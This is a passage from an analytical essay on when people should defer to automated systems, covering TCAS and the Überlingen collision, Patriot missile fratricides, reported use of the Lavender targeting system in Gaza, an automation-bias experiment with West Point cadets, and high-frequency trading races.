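The standard response to a first order is to react within five seconds and then change vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. That speed is 25 feet per second, and reaching it from level flight takes about three seconds. In 35 seconds, an aircraft that responds this way moves about 700 feet up or down. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height and one crew follows its order to descend. The vertical gap at closest approach then depends on the other crew:

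| What the other crew does | Vertical gap |
|---|---|
| Climbs as ordered | about 1,400 feet |
| Stays level | about 700 feet |
| Descends | about 0 feet |

A crew that ignores its TCAS order halves the protection, while a crew that does the opposite removes it, and the other crew's obedience helps cause the collision. A pilot who rejects an order therefore makes the other crew's order less effective too, whereas a driver who rejects a navigation system's route mostly bears the consequences alone. The pilot cannot correct for this by reasoning harder, because the right manoeuvre depends on what the other crew has been told, and only the two computers have that information.

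### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
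|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew starts it within about two seconds |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
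| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from the radar screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone but could not get through. To keep the aircraft properly separated, the Zurich controller would have had to tell the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier than he did.

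In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was to the left.

This crew deferred to a human authority rather than trusting their own judgment over a machine, and their manual gave them grounds to do so. It described visual observation and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, were no clearer. They preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" and did not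 cover an order that conflicted with a controller's instruction. Under Lange's rule, a conflict between authorities is a reason to revisit deference, but this crew had 36 seconds to do so.

The BFU concluded that the only acceptable response to a TCAS order is to follow it. It wrote that pilots should have the final power of decision in principle, but that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The facts of the accident support this. Both crews could probably see the other aircraft's lights, but nobody can reliably judge height or direction from lights on a dark night. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any orders, because the equipment for sending them to the ground automatically was not yet in use. TCAS should have had priority in those 36 seconds because its information was newer and more relevant, even if controllers are better at managing traffic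 the rest of the time.

TCAS also had a weakness. The version on board could reverse its instructions, but only once the aircraft to be told to climb was more than 100 feet above the other. These two descended at nearly the same altitude, so the Tupolev's computer kept instructing its crew to climb. The later version 7.1 can reverse the instructions in such a case.

ICAO rewrote its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow an order from the collision avoidance system even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its crew has reported an order.

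### Do pilots follow the orders?

Orders are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, counted one for every 6,567 flight hours over core Europe, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Michalski and Drozdowski also measured how pilots respond to TCAS orders. They used twelve months of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transponders report TCAS orders to the ground, which let the researchers compare each order with what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds and could classify the response to about 1,030 of them.

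*TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) classifies pilots' responses in two ways. The strict method uses only the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment after the order. It counts a climb order as followed if the aircraft is climbing at 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute, and as flown the wrong way if the aircraft is still descending. The adjusted method, added after experts commented on the first results, measures how far the vertical speed has changed since the order, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and assuming the standard acceleration.

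| Response | Strict, after 8 s | Strict, after 12 s | Adjusted, after 8 s | Adjusted, after 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Wrong way | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 34% figure mostly reflects the method. Nearly all the responses that the strict method classed as wrong-way were to orders to level off, and the aircraft were typically climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute when the order came. A pilot climbing at that rate who waits the permitted five seconds and then applies the standard acceleration will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, so the strict method can count the response as wrong-way. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the method overcounts wrong-way responses, and say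 that recordings from the aircraft would be needed to settle the question.

Some of the improvement at 12 seconds came from pilots who had needed longer, but the later measurement also leaves out orders that had already ended, so it covers only 1,004 of the original 1,176. Radar timing adds an uncertainty of up to four seconds.

The results for climb and descend orders are harder to dismiss. After eight seconds, pilots had followed 22% of climb orders by the strict method and 30% by the adjusted one. For descend orders, the figures were 25% and 34%. By the adjusted method, nearly a quarter of these orders produced no measurable response, and waiting until 12 seconds made little difference. Among the close encounters that the authors could compare, the average vertical separation was 407 feet in the four cases where aircraft followed a descend order and 60 feet in the two cases where they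 did the opposite. These samples are small, and the authors say that their study cannot show directly how much safety suffered.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to follow orders. A common explanation is that they can see the other aircraft and judge that there is no danger. That should happen mostly at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, but pilots also failed to follow many orders at high altitude.

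Level-off orders, which made up 65% of the total, suggest another reason. Suppose a controller has cleared an aircraft to climb to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. If the climbing aircraft rises fast, TCAS may predict a collision and order the crew to level off, although they were already about to do so. The crew has relevant evidence that TCAS lacks, and even defenders of pre-emption usually let people use their own reasons in such cases.

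Crews should still be required to obey TCAS, because levelling off a little early does almost no harm and a collision could kill everyone on both aircraft. The crew's evidence is also weaker than it looks, since they may have misheard the clearance or set the wrong altitude. TCAS exists to catch such mistakes, so the crew cannot rule them out by relying on their own belief about the clearance.

Following an order from the collision avoidance system usually means disconnecting the autopilot, leaving the assigned path and explaining this to a controller. Ignoring the order is easier, so the danger is that pilots will defer too little, unlike a hurried clerk who approves whatever the software suggests.

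### Letting the autopilot fly the order

One remedy is to avoid relying on the pilot's reaction. Citing Eurocontrol's findings, Airbus recommends two functions for its aircraft, one that connects TCAS to the autopilot so that the autopilot flies the ordered manoeuvre, and one that reduces the number of orders in congested airspace. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), tells crews to leave the autopilot connected if it can fly the order, and to watch it closely. IATA and Eurocontrol add that the pilot must take over if the autopilot does not hold the required vertical speed.

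Pilots who fly the order by hand must act to comply with it, but an autopilot connected to the collision avoidance system carries it out even if the crew freezes or hesitates. This should eliminate most late and weak responses. It is unclear how far it has done so, because Eurocontrol's results by aircraft type do not separate aircraft with the function from those without it.

Preventing unnecessary orders may matter as much, since each one gives a crew some reason to doubt the next. Pilots can help without new equipment by climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, as the associations recommend.

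### How much safer does it make flying?

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter*, written in the early 2000s, states that the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have the system and both crews follow its orders. The overview *Airborne collision avoidance system* gives a factor of about five for European airspace as a whole. About 4% of the original risk therefore remains under ideal conditions, and about 20% in practice.

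The two estimates come from different periods and may rest on different models, so the gap between them does not measure disobedience. It does show how much the benefit depends on conditions outside the computer. If every encounter had either the full benefit or none, a fivefold reduction would mean that about one encounter in six had none. Disobedience and missing equipment are both possible causes. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days, TCAS was out of service, switched off or absent on 1.4% of airline flights, and set to give warnings but no orders on another 0.6%.

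Even the lower estimate justifies the rule, because no crew has a comparable record of avoiding collisions by its own judgment in half a minute. The estimate would not justify relying on TCAS for routine separation. TCAS is a last resort for when the ordinary means of separation have failed.

A successor to TCAS, ACAS X, is now entering service. Engineers wrote TCAS's decision rules by hand. For ACAS X, they built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, and had a computer work out the best advice for a very large number of situations. The aircraft carries the results as a table. The computer has therefore compared expected losses in advance, at a scale no pilot could attempt. The European Union (2025) accepts the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. Crews still have to follow its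 advice, which can only be as good as the model and penalties its designers chose.

### When a crew may refuse, and when no order comes

According to IATA and EUROCONTROL, a crew may refuse an order if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence, particularly below 2,500 feet. A crew can apply these exceptions in seconds because they mostly depend on another alarm rather than a fresh assessment of the traffic. Seeing an aircraft outside does not justify refusing, since it may not be the one that triggered the order. Even a crew that refuses must not manoeuvre the opposite way, and the figures above show why. If it stays level, the other crew's manoeuvre still has some effect.

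TCAS issues no orders near the ground, because an order to descend could be fatal there and aircraft around an airport routinely pass close enough to trigger unnecessary alerts. According to the Tupolev's manual, which the BFU quotes, TCAS will not order a faster descent below 1,450 feet. It issues no climb or descend orders below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Lower still, it stops giving spoken warnings.

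On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the airliner's collision avoidance system had given its crew a "traffic, traffic" warning about 20 seconds earlier. The system did not then order a manoeuvre because the airliner was already too low, and pilots are trained not to manoeuvre on a warning alone. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they had the airliner in sight and would stay clear of it.

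TCAS gave no order before the collision, so the collision is not evidence against following TCAS orders. It does show the danger of treating the lack of an order as a sign that the path is clear, because TCAS is not validated for giving orders below 900 feet. Keeping aircraft apart at that height depends on routes, controllers and what pilots can see. Lowering the limit might prevent some collisions, but it would also produce more unnecessary orders close to the ground, where a sudden manoeuvre is most dangerous.

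### Acting when the pilot's time has run out

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, goes further by taking control without the pilot's approval to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control to the pilot.

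The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive steeply. A system that interrupted these normal manoeuvres could itself cause accidents, and pilots would switch it off.

Deference is also easier to justify because the system waits until the last moment to act. A conscious pilot who had noticed the danger would almost always have pulled up by then, so the likely alternative is a crash. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived towards the ground. The system had no human judgment to override when it pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the pilot survived.

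By the early 2020s, the system had saved more than ten pilots. A full assessment would also need to count the times it took control unnecessarily, since the system's designers considered avoiding such interventions more important than preventing crashes.

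## Patriot missiles and the Lavender target lists: seconds imposed and seconds chosen

A mistaken order from a collision avoidance system usually just makes an airline crew climb or descend needlessly, but an air-defence system that misclassifies an aircraft can kill its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The soldiers who fired believed that a missile was heading for them, and they had a minute or less to stop it. Two decades later, an Israeli intelligence officer told journalists of spending about 20 seconds on each name from a computer-generated list of suspected militants in Gaza before authorising a bombing, though no incoming missile required such a quick decision.

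### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

Patriot's radar follows objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by how it flies and whether it answers a coded radio query from the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system. Patriot has two modes (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

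Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned that engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are easier to make. In its first guidance, the Army therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because an operator working manually cannot intercept a ballistic missile in time. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but they shot none down. Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent and wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the danger. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

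### The Tornado

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew fired at an RAF Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the crew fired in self-defence.

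Several things that should have exposed the mistake had failed, mostly for unrelated reasons:

- **Classification criteria.** The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. They were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- **The aircraft's IFF.** The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure of a kind that the cockpit did not display. A ground check before take-off had found nothing wrong.
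- **The battery's IFF.** The battery could query the encrypted code, but its crew had not loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them more practice with generic threats than with false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had held fire longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

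So the limit was imposed, but the doctrine of engaging early left the crew less time to decide than the limit allowed. Firing early may leave time for a second shot, but the Army should have weighed that advantage against the information the crew would gain by waiting.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair, because the crew had little evidence against the classification and the rules counted a missing IFF reply as evidence for it. But a missing reply proves little if friendly aircraft often fail to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many earlier exercises.

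### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look at each target. Patriot could still track and classify objects in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq when Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. Commanders had added this step as a check, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough to fire at the target.

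The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command's findings instead describe an order to launch and emphasise how the mistake spread. Two batteries and the command centre each reported a missile, and each report made operators at the other stations more confident. Such agreement can be very weak evidence. Suppose that each of three stations reports a nonexistent missile one time in ten. All three will be wrong together one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if the same interference causes all their errors.

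The accounts also differ on the cause of the error. Central Command found that operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor, finding no missile, homed in on the F/A-18.

The Army had received warnings before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had accompanied a Patriot battalion, describes an employee of the manufacturer bursting into a command post and shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had almost shot down a Navy F-18. The Army later acknowledged in an internal report that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war, and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

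Riggs's unnamed sources add that the crew could have checked the target's speed, which might have distinguished an aircraft from a missile, but that the interceptors launched before anyone looked. The second F/A-18 then showed up as a missile on the screen of another battery, about 100 miles further south. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch. The next day, the battery involved in the shootdown saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once, and its officers no longer trusted the system enough to fire.

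This evidence is weaker than the official findings, partly because the battalion's data recorders were not working. If Hawley is right about the false track, the speed on the display might also have looked like a missile's. But the other battery's decision suggests that taking a few more seconds to look at the data could be enough to prevent a mistake.

### What nine interceptions did not show

Patriot did very well against real missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, its batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

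This record shows that Patriot could stop a missile. It does not show how likely it was that a missile symbol represented a missile. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every missile. Even a low rate of misclassification could therefore produce more false alarms than real ones. If the system recognised all nine missiles, the figures would be:

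| Sorties that Patriot mistakes for a missile | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |

Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, which the Army's published account does not mention. If Riggs is right, the bottom row is closest, although many of the false tracks did not correspond to any aircraft.

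Firing can be justified even when an alarm has only a 2% chance of being real. Suppose every shot at a false alarm killed two aircrew. Firing at all the alarms in the bottom row would then kill 820 people and stop nine missiles. That would be better than never firing if each missile would otherwise have killed more than about 91 people. Crews expected chemical warheads, and one site they were defending held 4,000 soldiers. The argument is weaker for the Tornado because an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens a radar and its crew, although losing the radar would also leave nearby troops less protected.

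But the Army had options besides firing at every alarm or at none. It could have narrowed the classification criteria, repaired the IFF system, or given returning aircraft a safe corridor, as the Defense Science Board recommended. These measures reduce the machine's errors without using any of the minute the crew had to respond. The time limit justified automating the interception, but it didn't justify trusting the machine's classification.

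The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. Hawley accepted that crews needed better training but doubted that anyone can reliably watch a nearly autonomous system. An Army general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once, closer human control could overwhelm the operators and let missiles through.

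Commanders could also overcorrect. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. As it turned out, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

### What journalists and the Israeli military say about Lavender

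In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. An extract in Longreads' *‘Lavender’* (2024) says that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen a name or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man.

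The investigation reported that the list included up to 37,000 people. According to Ynetnews, the sources said the military approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the system 90% accurate.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes its statement that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". A spokesman said that analysts must make an independent assessment and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve each target (Schrader, 2024, *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*). In a later statement, the IDF (2024) objected that media reports relied on unidentified sources. It also told The Washington Post, whose article the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had made targeting more accurate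 and reduced harm to civilians.

Some of the claims have more support than others. The military acknowledges that Lavender exists, and The Jerusalem Post reports that three people familiar with the systems separately told The Washington Post that it scored people by how likely they were to be militants. The 90% figure rests on unnamed sources. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing their own practice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is probably incorrect. They cite The Washington Post's reporting and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. RUSI, a British defence research institute, notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to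 outsiders.

If the reported figures are right, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, or 10% of a list of 37,000. Checking only that the target is a man would catch almost none of these errors, because a man with no connection to Hamas would also pass. The 90% accuracy figure also leaves out everyone else a strike might kill, so a correct name is not enough to make a strike acceptable.

The accuracy figure might not have stayed valid either. According to The Jerusalem Post, frequent changes of address or phone number could raise a person's score. These might have been useful signs in peacetime, but many ordinary families had to keep moving once the bombing began. A sample from before the displacement would be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, lists the lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about Israel's systems. Without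 them, the military would have little chance of noticing a rise in the error rate.

### Who set the clock in Gaza?

An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews blamed pressure from above: "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets." Before the war, in a 2021 book, a writer whom +972 identified as the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit had complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to the extract in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024).

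Such a war has real deadlines. A militant commander may stay in one building for only an hour, and someone planning an attack may carry it out if nobody stops them. But a strike depends on judging both that the person is a militant and that they are in the building now. Only the location check has to wait until the last hour. Analysts can check days or weeks earlier whether someone on a standing list is a militant.

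Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in less than five weeks. Half an hour may not be enough to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, and qualified analysts are scarce in wartime. Still, the comparison suggests that a 20-second limit would mostly reflect staffing and the demand for targets. Opinio Juris allows that Lavender's lists could have been a useful starting point if there had been enough analysts to check each name.

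The military says its analysts carried out independent checks. If so, the objection to a 20-second review does not apply. The military could help settle this factual dispute by releasing data on how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected.

### Automation bias or misuse?

Some writers have called the reported use of Lavender an example of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, because automation bias requires that operators have access to contrary evidence. If the operators had no reasonable chance to verify a name or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

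This distinction affects who should change what. If analysts have time but ignore the evidence, better training or a different display might help. If their superiors allow them 20 seconds, even a perfectly sceptical analyst will miss most errors, and the remedy is more time or fewer targets. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of Britain's GCHQ intelligence agency, likewise said that if things were going wrong, the cause was the rules people had set, not malfunctioning machines.

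Jovchevski and colleagues' conclusion depends on operators having too little time, which the reporting does not quite establish. Officers who did not have to examine the raw intelligence may still have been able to. If an officer had an hour and used 20 seconds of it, automation bias is again a possible explanation. Both faults could also occur together, since an institution that rewards volume gives its staff a reason not to examine the intelligence.

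The same reasoning complicates their view of Patriot. They attribute both shootdowns to automation bias, arguing that operators followed the classification despite seeing that some displays were wrong. This may fit the F/A-18, because false tracks had been appearing for weeks. It fits the Tornado poorly, because the Patriot crew had a minute to decide, no proper link to headquarters and orders to trust the machine. By the standard that Jovchevski and colleagues apply to Lavender, most of the fault in the Tornado case lies with the doctrine.

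### The argument for deciding faster than the enemy

Commanders have a stronger reason for speed than saving labour. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher fires and then drives away after ten minutes. A force that can find, check and strike it in eight minutes will destroy it, but if checking takes four minutes longer, the strike will hit an empty road and the launcher will fire again. The delay may lead to more deaths than the extra checking would have prevented. In the calculation used earlier, these deaths belong in *K*, the term for checking and delay, which can be enormous in war. If both sides reason this way, each must keep up with the other. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures, which shortens the time from detecting a target to firing at it.

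Citing Bloomberg's reporting from March, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Senior commanders received in minutes information that had once taken hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, a 20-person American unit using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

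These reports describe speed and volume, but they do not establish how often Maven was wrong in Iran, how long anyone spent on each target, or whether commanders deferred to it. A system that delivers information sooner can leave more time for judgment. If collecting the data once took five hours and now takes five minutes, a commander could spend half an hour checking it and still act far sooner. Commanders choose whether to use the saved time for checking or for more targets.

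Errors also weaken the argument from speed, because a quick strike on the wrong vehicle kills the people in it and leaves the launcher free to fire again. The argument applies only to targets that will soon move or attack, so it gives no reason to rush the decision about whether a man on a list is a militant.

Escalation is a different danger because it can make speed harmful even when speed helps each side separately. If one country's system mistakes an exercise for an attack and its commanders respond within minutes, the other country faces a real attack and has just as little time to find out why. Competition sets this time limit, as it does for traders, but no exchange or regulator can relax it for both sides.

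International efforts have so far focused largely on the operator. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Under the provision that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train personnel to understand such systems and avoid automation bias. Training may help people use their time better, but it does not give them more time to decide.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

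Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are especially prone to automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in an online experiment. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They were among 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same experiment in a 2022 survey.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they each classified ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested.

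The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds with wrong AI advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

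Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. Considering an adviser's testing protects people only if what they hear about it is true and relevant. Before the Iraq war, the general in charge of the Patriot units told Riggs he was comfortable with the system because of its many test shots, but those had not prepared it for skies full of friendly aircraft.

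The researchers expected cadets to be better at accepting good advice too, but found no difference. They classed 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as "algorithm aversion", meaning that the participant did not switch when the AI was right. These figures are probably too high because, judging by the number of rounds, the analysis seems to include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

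Rejecting a system's correct output can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that their training made the difference. They were volunteers from a selective academy, and they answered three years after the comparison group, by which time many more people had used AI. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing lose little by following advice. However, the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

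The experiment also did not reproduce the pressures on a Patriot crew or a targeting office. Nobody would die if a cadet was wrong, and no superior was demanding more identifications or telling the cadets to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues accept that military procedures requiring more trust than a system's accuracy warrants can lead to equally bad results, even when individual operators show no automation bias.

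## Automated trading: when competition creates the need for speed

Competition also determines how fast firms must act in stock markets. On the London Stock Exchange, the winner of a typical race to trade on new information beats the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so a firm whose traders approved each order would never win such a race. It has to let software decide or give up this kind of trading.

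A trading firm needs to act in microseconds only because other firms do. Little outside the market requires such speed. A pension fund that plans to keep its shares for ten years loses almost nothing by buying them a second later. This competition can justify each firm in deferring to reliable software, but whether the market should work this way remains an open question.

### One stale quote and two firms

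Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the race for speed results from a flaw in exchange rules. Most exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. When public news changes what a share is worth, one firm's order has to come first, even if every firm saw the news at the same moment and reacted equally fast.

Suppose firm A offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 and to buy 1,000 at £9.99. It profits from the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. Then prices jump in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.06. A's offer to sell is out of date, or *stale*. A sends a message to cancel it, while firm B sends an order to buy. If B's message arrives first, B gains 5p a share, or £50, and A loses £50. If the firms are equally fast, each wins half the time, so on average A loses £25 and B gains £25.

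Now suppose that either firm can buy a faster connection, at a cost of £10 per race, and that a firm with a faster connection than its rival always wins:

| | B keeps the old connection | B buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old connection | A loses £25, B gains £25 | A loses £50, B gains £40 |
| A buys the faster one | A loses £10, B gains nothing | A loses £35, B gains £15 |

Each firm is £15 better off buying the faster connection, whatever the other firm does. But when both buy it, they are equally fast again, and each has spent £10 without gaining an advantage. A also has to recover its £35, so it widens its spread, and ordinary investors pay more to trade.

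Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*, which work like this:

1. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without displaying them.
2. At the end of the interval, it finds the price at which the number of shares on offer matches the number that buyers want.
3. All the trades take place at that one price, and arriving earlier within the interval brings no advantage.

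A lead of 10 microseconds now helps B only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, A's cancellation arrives in time. Even if A is too slow, B can no longer count on buying at £10.01. Other firms have seen the same news, and they will compete on price instead of speed, bidding against each other until the price is close to £10.06, which A then receives.

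Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would still leave decisions to software, because a person can't approve a trade that quickly. But they would let firms run automatic safety checks on the software with less risk of losing trades. When firms win races by 10 microseconds, a firm that spends 1,000 microseconds on a safety check will lose. In a batch auction, the same check would make an order late only about one time in a hundred.

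### What the race costs

Exchanges' ordinary records show only successful orders, so researchers could not tell from them whether a race had taken place or who had lost it. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

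They found about 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100 index, or roughly one a minute. These races made up 22% of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner's trade was losing money one second later. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

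Small sums add up over so many races. An investor trading £10,000 of shares paid a little over £3 in spread, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races accounted for about 50p of it. Ending the races would cut this cost by 17%. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, they estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion under other assumptions.

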